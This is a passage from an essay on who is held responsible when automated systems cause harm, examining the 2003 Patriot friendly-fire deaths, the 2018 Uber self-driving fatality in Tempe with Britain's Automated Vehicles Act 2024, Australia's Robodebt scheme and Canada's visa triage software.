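Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was charged or disciplined. In Parliament, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin stressed that "no single cause was to blame".

The F/A-18 case is less clear. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted", but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors after launch. Both accounts may be accurate, since such a reprimand is an administrative measure. It is not clear whether the Army issued it.

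Hawley thought the reprimand unfair and a product of hindsight. The timing supports his view. White saw the launch and tried to evade, but the missiles reached him in less than 10 seconds, his father said in interviews cited by NBC News. In that time the director would have had to recognise the mistake, give up a belief that two batteries had just confirmed, and order an abort. If the Army had held the director solely responsible for White's death, he would have been a moral crumple zone. It would have been fairer to criticise him for the launch order, which violated procedure, because he gave it before those last seconds began. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

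Several official bodies investigated the three deaths and described in detail what went wrong. Their investigations also led to no publicly reported penalty for the people who had set the criteria, left the IFF faults in place or approved the training.

### Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

The main US policy on such weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot's automatic mode fits this definition even though the operator can intervene.

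The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and a commander may exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on. The directive also calls for realistic testing, adequate training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Under the 2023 text, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary can waive review in cases of urgent military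 need.

Defensive weapons are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them, they protect crewed bases or vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one, and they target objects, not people. The reasoning is sound, because a person who had to approve every interception could not keep up with a large salvo. But Patriot's automatic mode was made for this purpose, and it still killed three people. A battery that moves forward with an army, like the one near Karbala, may not count as defending a fixed base, so the exemption might not cover every use of Patriot. Exempt weapons don't need a senior official to approve their design, but they must still meet the rules on testing and training.

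Hawley had little faith in such standards. For roughly 20 years before he wrote, systems like Patriot had been subject to a similar requirement, "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The directive's requirements for testing and usable controls are more specific, but the word "appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as "positive human control" was.

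Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. In 2019 they agreed on nonbinding guiding principles, including that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be a treaty, and to report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text, and the group had not agreed on one by the end of 2025. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority, voted 166 to 3 for further consultations in New York, but its resolutions cannot bind states either.

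### Does command responsibility close the gap?

Military lawyers often answer worries about a responsibility gap by saying that commanders are always responsible for the weapons under their command. A commander chooses a battery's mode, where it operates and for how long. After the Tornado was shot down, somebody decided to keep the batteries in automatic mode with the launchers on standby, and that person could have been asked to justify the decision.

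Tests had already revealed Patriot's misclassifications, and a commander who knew of them and still chose the automatic mode under busy air routes could fairly be held responsible for the result. The usual objection is that nobody could have predicted that a false track would appear near Karbala on April 2 and draw a missile onto White's aircraft, but responsibility does not usually require that much foresight. A driver with bad brakes is responsible for hitting a pedestrian even without knowing in advance which one it would be. Hawley similarly says that specialists are poor at predicting when and how often operators of automated systems will err, but very good at predicting what kinds of error they will make.

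Many commanders did not know that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles, or at least nobody had made sure that they did. The training courses had not covered the test results, and the Army had encouraged users to believe that the system would not make this mistake. A commander who does not know how the system can fail cannot meet the tracing condition. The commander also had no say over the classification criteria in the software. Many engineers, officials and contractors had shaped those criteria over the years, some of them almost 20 years earlier.

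Criminal law does not settle who is responsible. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But a subordinate must have committed a crime, and investigators found no negligence by the Tornado crew, let alone a crime.

Commanders can therefore be held responsible for choosing to use a weapon, provided that they have been told how it fails. Responsibility for the design would require someone more senior to sign for the known faults and be obliged to tell commanders about them. Directive 3000.09 exempts certain defensive systems from senior review, so the review does not give anyone that responsibility for those systems.

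### The cost of waiting for approval

After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be obtained, so the decision, in Hawley's words, "took Patriot out of the fight". Nobody died as a result, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to shoot down. The rule was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

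The military case against such a rule is that waiting also kills people. In 1991 a software fault stopped Patriot from intercepting a Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 US soldiers. In 2003 Patriot's two errors killed three people, but it also engaged nine missiles. Never firing would have led to more deaths overall if those nine missiles had killed more than three people. Some might have landed harmlessly, but with troops and cities below, and fears of chemical warheads, they could easily have killed more than that.

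This comparison is between firing and never firing, but the inquiries mostly recommended other changes. Narrower criteria, working transponders and safe corridors would have protected the aircraft without delaying shots at real missiles. A pause of a few seconds might also be worth the risk when the likely target is the battery itself and many friendly aircraft are in the area.

Requiring human approval for every shot is hardest to justify during a mass attack, when even Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that Patriot needs a high degree of automation. A commander could in principle use the automatic mode during such an attack and the semi-automatic mode at other times. But the Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve defence against missiles and aircraft at the same time, when a crew would need quick automatic fire against some tracks and human judgement about others.

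## Self-driving cars: the Tempe death and Britain's 2024 Act

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car owned by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software did not brake, and the employee in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had only a screen to go by, Vasquez could have seen the danger through the windscreen. She was convicted of a crime, but Uber was not. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle who is responsible before a crash happens, by assigning responsibility to companies and limiting what the law can demand of the person in the driver's seat.

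### The last six seconds

The fullest account of the Tempe death is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at 44 mph on a route that Uber's test cars had covered about 50,000 times.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the object's type and earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. Uber had also not programmed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was doing.

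| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified as an unknown object, expected to stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, expected to stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, expected to stay still |
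| 2.5 | Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; a one-second delay before braking begins |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

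She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber had added the delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. For one second, the software held back hard braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. After that, the car would brake at up to about 0.7 g, but only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, which would do little to reduce the force of the crash.

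The one-second delay was also meant to give the driver time to take over. The design relied entirely on her during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off while driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British test centre's trial with a dummy, the same model of car also stopped in time or slowed significantly.

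### What an attentive driver could have done

Vasquez would have had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her. Uber's dash camera did not show Herzberg until about two seconds before the impact, but it made the road look darker than it was. Four days later, police recreated the scene under the same lighting, with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle. A colleague driving the car at 5 mph could see the officer from 637 feet away.

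At the first detection, the car was still leaving a curve, where drivers do not usually look far beyond their own lane. It reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight would have stopped in time, and estimated the overall time available at 2 to 4 seconds.

The estimate looks cautious. It appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time to impact, but a car braking to a stop travels only half as far as it would at constant speed in the same time. Calculated from distance, the driver would have had roughly another 0.7 seconds.

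Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She then turned the wheel within a second, which is a fairly normal reaction time. Under the timing condition, detection took up almost all of the window, and a faster reaction could not have made up for that.

An alarm might have brought the driver's eyes back to the road sooner. Earlier on the trip, the car had warned her that it was about to stop driving itself, and she had taken control three seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to an alarm when the car first detected Herzberg, she would have had 2.6 seconds left before the impact, slightly more than the car needed to stop. But at that point the software had classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path. An alarm for every such object would have sounded constantly, and drivers would soon have ignored it.

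### How long drivers need to take over

In most takeover experiments, people sit in a driving simulator while the car drives itself, and then have to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 such studies and found a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing something that made them look away.

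Some drivers need much longer than average to take back control from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive at 70 mph in a simulator and asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people watching the road and 6.1 seconds for people reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds.

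Drivers who take back the wheel may also drive badly at first. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with less time decided faster but generally made worse decisions. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

These results do not transfer directly to Tempe. The participants usually received a clear request, whereas Vasquez had to notice the hazard herself. Simulator drivers also know they cannot be hurt and researchers are watching them, so the experiments are weak evidence about someone alone in a car on a familiar route, whose more serious problem is staying attentive. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The same research shows that they detect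 failures less reliably when the system rarely fails, so improving a self-driving car can make its human supervisor less effective.

### Vasquez's fault and Uber's

Prosecutors first considered whether to charge Uber. Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with the company. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. She asked for expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

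In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program, not at the television show playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

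The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. It was streaming a show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, including on pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and it prohibited phone use.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Vasquez did not need to respond instantly, since an attentive driver had at least two seconds. She also had a clear view and a working brake, so she had too much control to be simply a moral crumple zone and bore real fault.

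Uber had nevertheless made her lapse more likely and more dangerous. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one so it could run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators using their phones, which should have warned managers that operators were not watching the road. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations, who also did that job, had no experience in safety management.

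The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Vasquez was answerable for looking away, but she was the only person charged. Other people had decided to switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, delay the software's own hard braking and leave her alone in the car.

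Uber's later changes show how much it could have done before the crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the braking delay and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

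### How Britain assigns responsibility in advance

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The government must write its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet this test. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and it must appear on a public register. A victim's family or a police officer could therefore find out which company is responsible for the car without investigating its suppliers.

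The rest depends on whether the car needs a person who can take over. If it does, that person is the "user-in-charge", someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it. *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), Part 2 of the Act, gives this person immunity from offences arising from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

A user with this immunity can still commit an offence by being drunk or unqualified, leaving the car parked illegally, or using the self-driving feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state. A user who tampers with the equipment to make the feature work where it is not authorised loses the immunity.

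If the car needs no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, such as a breakdown. Using a driverless car on the road without licensed oversight is a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

Vasquez would not have qualified for the immunity, which covers people whom the car allows to stop watching. Under the Act, a vehicle does not travel "autonomously" if someone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, and that was her job. A British safety driver employed to do the same would still be an ordinary driver in law.

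### When the car asks for help

A "transition demand" is the car's request that the user take control within a set time, the transition period. The Act instructs the government to require, as far as reasonably practicable, a period long enough for the user to prepare and take over, but it does not specify a number of seconds. The car must keep driving safely and legally during the period, give a further warning at the end of it, and deal safely with a user who does not respond.

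Suppose a car driving itself at 60 mph approaches roadworks it cannot handle and gives its user 10 seconds to take control. The user's liability depends on when the driving that would amount to an offence takes place, which may be slightly before the collision.

| What happens | The user's criminal liability for the driving |
|---|---|
| The car drives into a barrier after 7 seconds, before the user has taken over | Immune, because the period has not ended |
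| The user takes over after 6 seconds, but the car's earlier driving has already made a collision unavoidable | Immune, unless the user's own driving falls below that of a careful and competent driver and contributes to the offence |
| The user ignores the demand, and the car hits the barrier after 12 seconds | No immunity, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response |
| The user ignores the demand, and after 12 seconds the car swerves into another lane when it should have stopped safely | Immune, if the swerve breached the requirement to deal safely with an unresponsive user |

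In the first case, the self-driving entity would have to explain why the car did not keep driving safely while it waited. In the third, the user loses the immunity but is not automatically guilty. The law treats the user as a driver who behaved as the user actually did, not as the cause of everything the car did.

A user who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended. To rely on the exception for unsafe handling, as in the last case, the user needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Much of that evidence will be in the car's records, so the user will depend on data held by the company.

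Ten seconds would have been enough for most participants in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment to take back control, but not for the slowest. The requirement that the car deal safely with an unresponsive user therefore matters more than the exact length of the period. If the car can always stop somewhere safe, missing a demand to take over only causes a delay. Otherwise, safety still depends on the user recovering their attention in time.

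### Taking a whole fleet off the road

People inside a car can stop only that car, but a fault in its software may affect every car of the same type. Uber suspended its public-road testing in every city the day after Herzberg's death. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor ordered that Uber's permission to test in the state be suspended.

The British Act gives the transport secretary a similar power. An authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type. The transport secretary can suspend it without the company's agreement if a vehicle commits a traffic offence, breaches a requirement or no longer meets the self-driving test, and can also suspend it on suspicion alone while investigating. A suspension takes effect when the transport secretary issues the notice to the company, or at a later time set in the notice.

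This legal veto removes the cars' permission to drive themselves but does not stop a car that is already moving. Users may not hear about it immediately, so the Act protects those who could not reasonably have known. The government must also set requirements that reduce the chance of people unknowingly using a suspended car.

California gives emergency officials a narrower and faster power. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, an official can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that marks out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its driverless fleet to leave or avoid the area. Under the law, this duty applies from July 1, 2026.

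Two minutes is far too long to prevent a collision like the one in Tempe, but it is fast enough for a fire or a flood, where the danger is that cars will drive into an area officials need to keep clear. The officials know where the emergency is and the company can redirect the cars, so neither could do the job as well alone. The arrangement depends on the message reaching a person or system that can act on it at once, which Nasdaq's first call to Citigroup failed to do. A car that has lost its connection or broken down in the road cannot be redirected, so someone will have to move it.

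London may face the same problem. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) describes evidence of disjointed encounters between driverless cars and emergency services. The committee wants Transport for London, the city's transport authority, to require clear plans for such encounters before it consents to a driverless service.

### Can a company answer for a death?

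Making a company responsible is simpler than searching for a person to blame, and a company can pay compensation, correct a whole fleet and lose its licence. But this may leave no individual with a strong personal reason to prevent the harm. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and the manager who approved a dangerous design may have moved to another job.

The Automated Vehicles Act meets this objection only for the information a company gives to the transport secretary. The government can require the company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for that information. If the company gives false or misleading information about safety, or withholds what it must disclose, the nominated person also commits the offence unless they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it also commits it. The maximum sentence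 is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years for the aggravated offence, which applies when the correct information would have revealed a heightened risk of a kind of incident that then kills or seriously injures someone.

These offences are a sensible place to start, because a regulator can hardly judge a car's safety without honest data. But they do not cover an executive who makes a bad decision and reports it honestly. If a British company told the government about a one-second braking delay like Uber's, the offences would not apply to whoever had approved it. The government could refuse or withdraw the authorisation, and the general criminal law would still apply, but prosecutors would have to prove an individual's guilt without relying on a duty assigned to that person in advance.

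Britain's senior managers regime for banks goes further because it also covers how an executive runs part of the business. A comparable duty for self-driving cars could make one person responsible for decisions about braking, driver alerts and supervision. It would need the same reasonable-steps test, because fatal crashes will sometimes happen even under a careful executive.

### The Act in late 2026

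Most of this system was not yet operating in late 2026. The government plans to implement the full Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, and the Department for Transport has given the second half of that year as the start. A consultation on the remaining rules closed in March 2026. Until the government can authorise vehicles, nobody can be a user-in-charge, so the immunity remains untested.

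One part of the Act took effect on May 15, 2026, when the government opened a permit scheme for automated passenger services, which allows taxi-like and bus-like trials without a driver. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, notes that the section on civil sanctions for breaking the scheme's rules did not take effect that day. Restrictions on marketing driver-assistance features as self-driving will follow on January 7, 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

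Under the permit scheme, the national government and Transport for London can each veto a taxi-like service in London, because the government grants the permits but needs Transport for London's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants the city to license these services itself, as it already does with ordinary taxis.

In September 2026 Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in self-driving cars in London, but they did not use the new scheme. As Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. Each has a licensed driver who must stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. By then, no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. These drivers are in much the same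 legal position as Vasquez was, and their own and their passengers' safety still depends partly on how well their employers help them stay attentive.

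## Australia's Robodebt scheme

In a scheme nicknamed Robodebt, the Australian government used an automated calculation from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Officials had about five years to stop the scheme, whereas the decisions in Tempe had to be made in seconds. Before the method was first used, government lawyers had questioned whether it was legal. In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, led by Catherine Holmes. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces her overview of what went wrong. Sums from here until the discussion of Canada are in Australian dollars.

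### How averaging created false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, obtained employer-reported income from the tax office, often as a single figure for the whole financial year. The department's software divided this figure evenly among the fortnights. If the average was high enough to reduce a fortnight's payment, and the recipient had declared less, the software recorded an overpayment.

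Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the second half. For simplicity, assume the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
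| Benefit paid | none claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $175 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to $5,525, although this person declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Human Services could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total demand to $6,077.50.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their income is irregular. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, noted in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to be affected, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

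### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years, but it used a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the discrepancy, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

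Robodebt removed most of this work. The 2015 plan was to carry out 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible. By late 2016 Human Services was sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of cases it had previously reviewed in a year.

Recipients now had to disprove the debt. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some of their employers had closed or would not help. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses, and only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots had contacted the department.

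People could also incur a debt by responding to the letter. It asked them to confirm their employer and total earnings, and many did so because the annual figure was correct. Nobody warned them that the software would average it. By January 27, 2017, 99,404 recipients had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The notices did not explain how the software had calculated the debts.

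A ten-minute review of each case would have taken

20,000 × 10 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 3,333 hours a week.

That is about 89 people working 37.5 hours a week, or 111 if each spent 30 hours on files. At $120,000 per person, the larger team would have cost about $13 million a year. The government expected the reviews to save more than $1 billion, so it could have afforded a brief check. Full investigations of the old kind would have been much harder to staff, because at three hours a case they would have taken 2,000 people.

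Human review does not help if the reviewer has to apply the same faulty rule as the automated system. A reviewer might have noticed in ten minutes that someone had claimed benefits for only half the year, but would still have approved the false debt if managers had told reviewers to accept averaged income as proof.

### Officials who could have stopped it

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which sets welfare policy, advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law |
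| February 2015 | Social Services minister Scott Morrison approves further work on the proposal, including on the legal changes needed |
| March 2015 | Cabinet's budget committee approves a version that does not mention averaging |
| January 2017 | Human Services pauses the online system |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reports that the system follows the law |
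| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise in a draft that averaging is not permissible |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, rejects averaging as proof of a debt |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averaged income alone |

Morrison was told in a briefing in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. Eleven days after he signed the briefing, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that said no legislation was required. The proposal also said, falsely, that the department would not change how it assessed income. Changing the law would have meant asking Parliament to alter retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition.

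By early 2017, newspapers were full of reports of false debts, and the Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. The Department of Human Services paused it. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department used the pause to work on problems recipients had experienced, and the system resumed after the Ombudsman's report.

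The Ombudsman asked whether averaging was legal. Social Services first gave him a new in-house opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The opinion cited no legislation or case law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and told him that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct their income, although the plan had always included that opportunity. The Ombudsman chose not to question the legality of averaging in his report, which ministers then used to answer critics. His investigation therefore made the scheme harder to stop.

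Human Services started 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). About four-fifths of the reviews therefore began after the scheme's faults had become apparent.

The solicitors never finalised their 2018 draft, and nobody in government acted on it. Officials had known of the legal problem since before the scheme began, so the timing condition does not explain the failure to act. The scheme's promised savings were already in the budget, and stopping it would have meant admitting that the debts were unlawful.

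### Why successful appeals did not stop the method

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several tribunal members set debts aside because income averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services followed the order in each case, usually by looking for other evidence of income, but kept averaging other people's income.

A tribunal decision of this kind changed one person's debt but left the rule in the software. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, observed that the coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them. A caseworker who keeps losing appeals may start to decide cases differently, but this software would repeat the error the following week. Even if the tribunal had overturned 100 debts a week, Human Services would have been sending 200 times as many notices.

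The law required the head of Social Services to take relevant tribunal decisions into account when applying policy. Human Services should have referred these decisions to Social Services, which could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal for a clearer answer. The departments generally did neither. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn that the same argument had already succeeded. Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled against the scheme five times as a tribunal member and testified that he then lost his post, as The New Daily (2024) reported.

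Conceding a single case could protect the averaging method from a court ruling. When a recipient named Masterton took the government to the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case, instead of defending averaging and obtaining a ruling. A second case, brought by a recipient named Amato, ended in a settlement that included a court declaration that averaged income from tax records could not establish a debt. The declaration applied to the reasoning behind every debt calculated this way, and the government announced the end of the practice shortly before the settlement became final.

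The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends that officials alert senior staff to tribunal decisions with wider legal significance, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also proposes a body to audit automated decisions. These measures would make it harder to treat a general defect as a series of isolated mistakes. The government accepted all 56 main recommendations, some only in principle. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

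### Who answered for it

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. Compensation took longer. A first class-action settlement paid out about $112 million in 2022, but the claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered officials' attempts to mislead investigators. The Federal Court approved a further $475 million on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment is about $3,800. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the company that financed the case was still contesting its share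 in August 2026.

Payments could not repair all of the harm. Two young men died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices, and the judge thanked their mothers for their part in the litigation.

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: Morrison, by then a former prime minister, Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, Annette Musolino, its chief lawyer, and three other senior officials, Mark Withnell, Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert. According to *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025), the anti-corruption commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate, essentially because it thought doing so would add nothing of public value. It later reversed that decision and put a deputy in charge because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

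In March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four of corruption. They attributed Morrison's failure to recognise the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

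Neither Withnell nor Wilson was referred to prosecutors. The anti-corruption body decides on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and key admissions were not admissible in criminal proceedings. The power to compel answers helped investigators establish what had happened but made it harder to punish anyone for it. The Greens, an opposition party, complained in The Point (2026) that the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free".

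A separate disciplinary inquiry, which ended in September 2024, found that Campbell had breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times and her successor, Renée Leon, 13 times. Both had already left the public service, which could therefore no longer demote or dismiss them. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former officials.

Robodebt's software did what officials had designed it to do, and several of them knew the legal objection to it, so the scheme did not create the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. Unlike Knight's chief executive, who signed for controls without knowing about their defects, these officials did not act on what they knew. The anti-corruption body had to decide only whether officials' conduct met the legal definition of corruption, so clearing someone does not mean that they did their job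 well.

### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department gives software a more limited role. In 2018 it began using a model to sort visitor visa applications from China and India, and in 2022 it extended the system to all other countries. For the most routine applications, the software can record that the applicant is eligible, but an officer still checks for problems such as a criminal record and makes the final decision. All other applications go to an officer for a full assessment. The software cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal.

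If the software is unsure about an applicant, a person has to look at the case, whereas an unanswered Robodebt letter led to a debt. Mistaken approvals can still do harm, but the applicant does not have to prove a computer wrong.

Critics doubt that this fully protects applicants. The model learned partly from officers' past decisions, and Petra Molnar and Lex Gill warned in *Bots at the Gate* (2018) that automation could reproduce discrimination in immigration decisions. In focus groups held for the department in 2021, employees described colleagues who stereotyped Nigerians as untrustworthy. If such attitudes influenced the training decisions, some applicants would be less likely to get the quick approval. They would wait longer, and an officer might treat the lack of a favourable finding as suspicious.

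Lawyers have also criticised Chinook, a separate tool that displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet and helps officers write refusals from standard text. They argue that it encourages officers to refuse people without reading their files properly. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), the Federal Court held that an officer, not software, had refused a work permit, and that the test was the reasonableness of the refusal, whether or not the department had used AI.

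This evidence shows how bias could enter the process, but not how often it changes a result. The department could measure that by sending a random sample of applications to officers unsorted and comparing their refusal rate with that of sorted applications.

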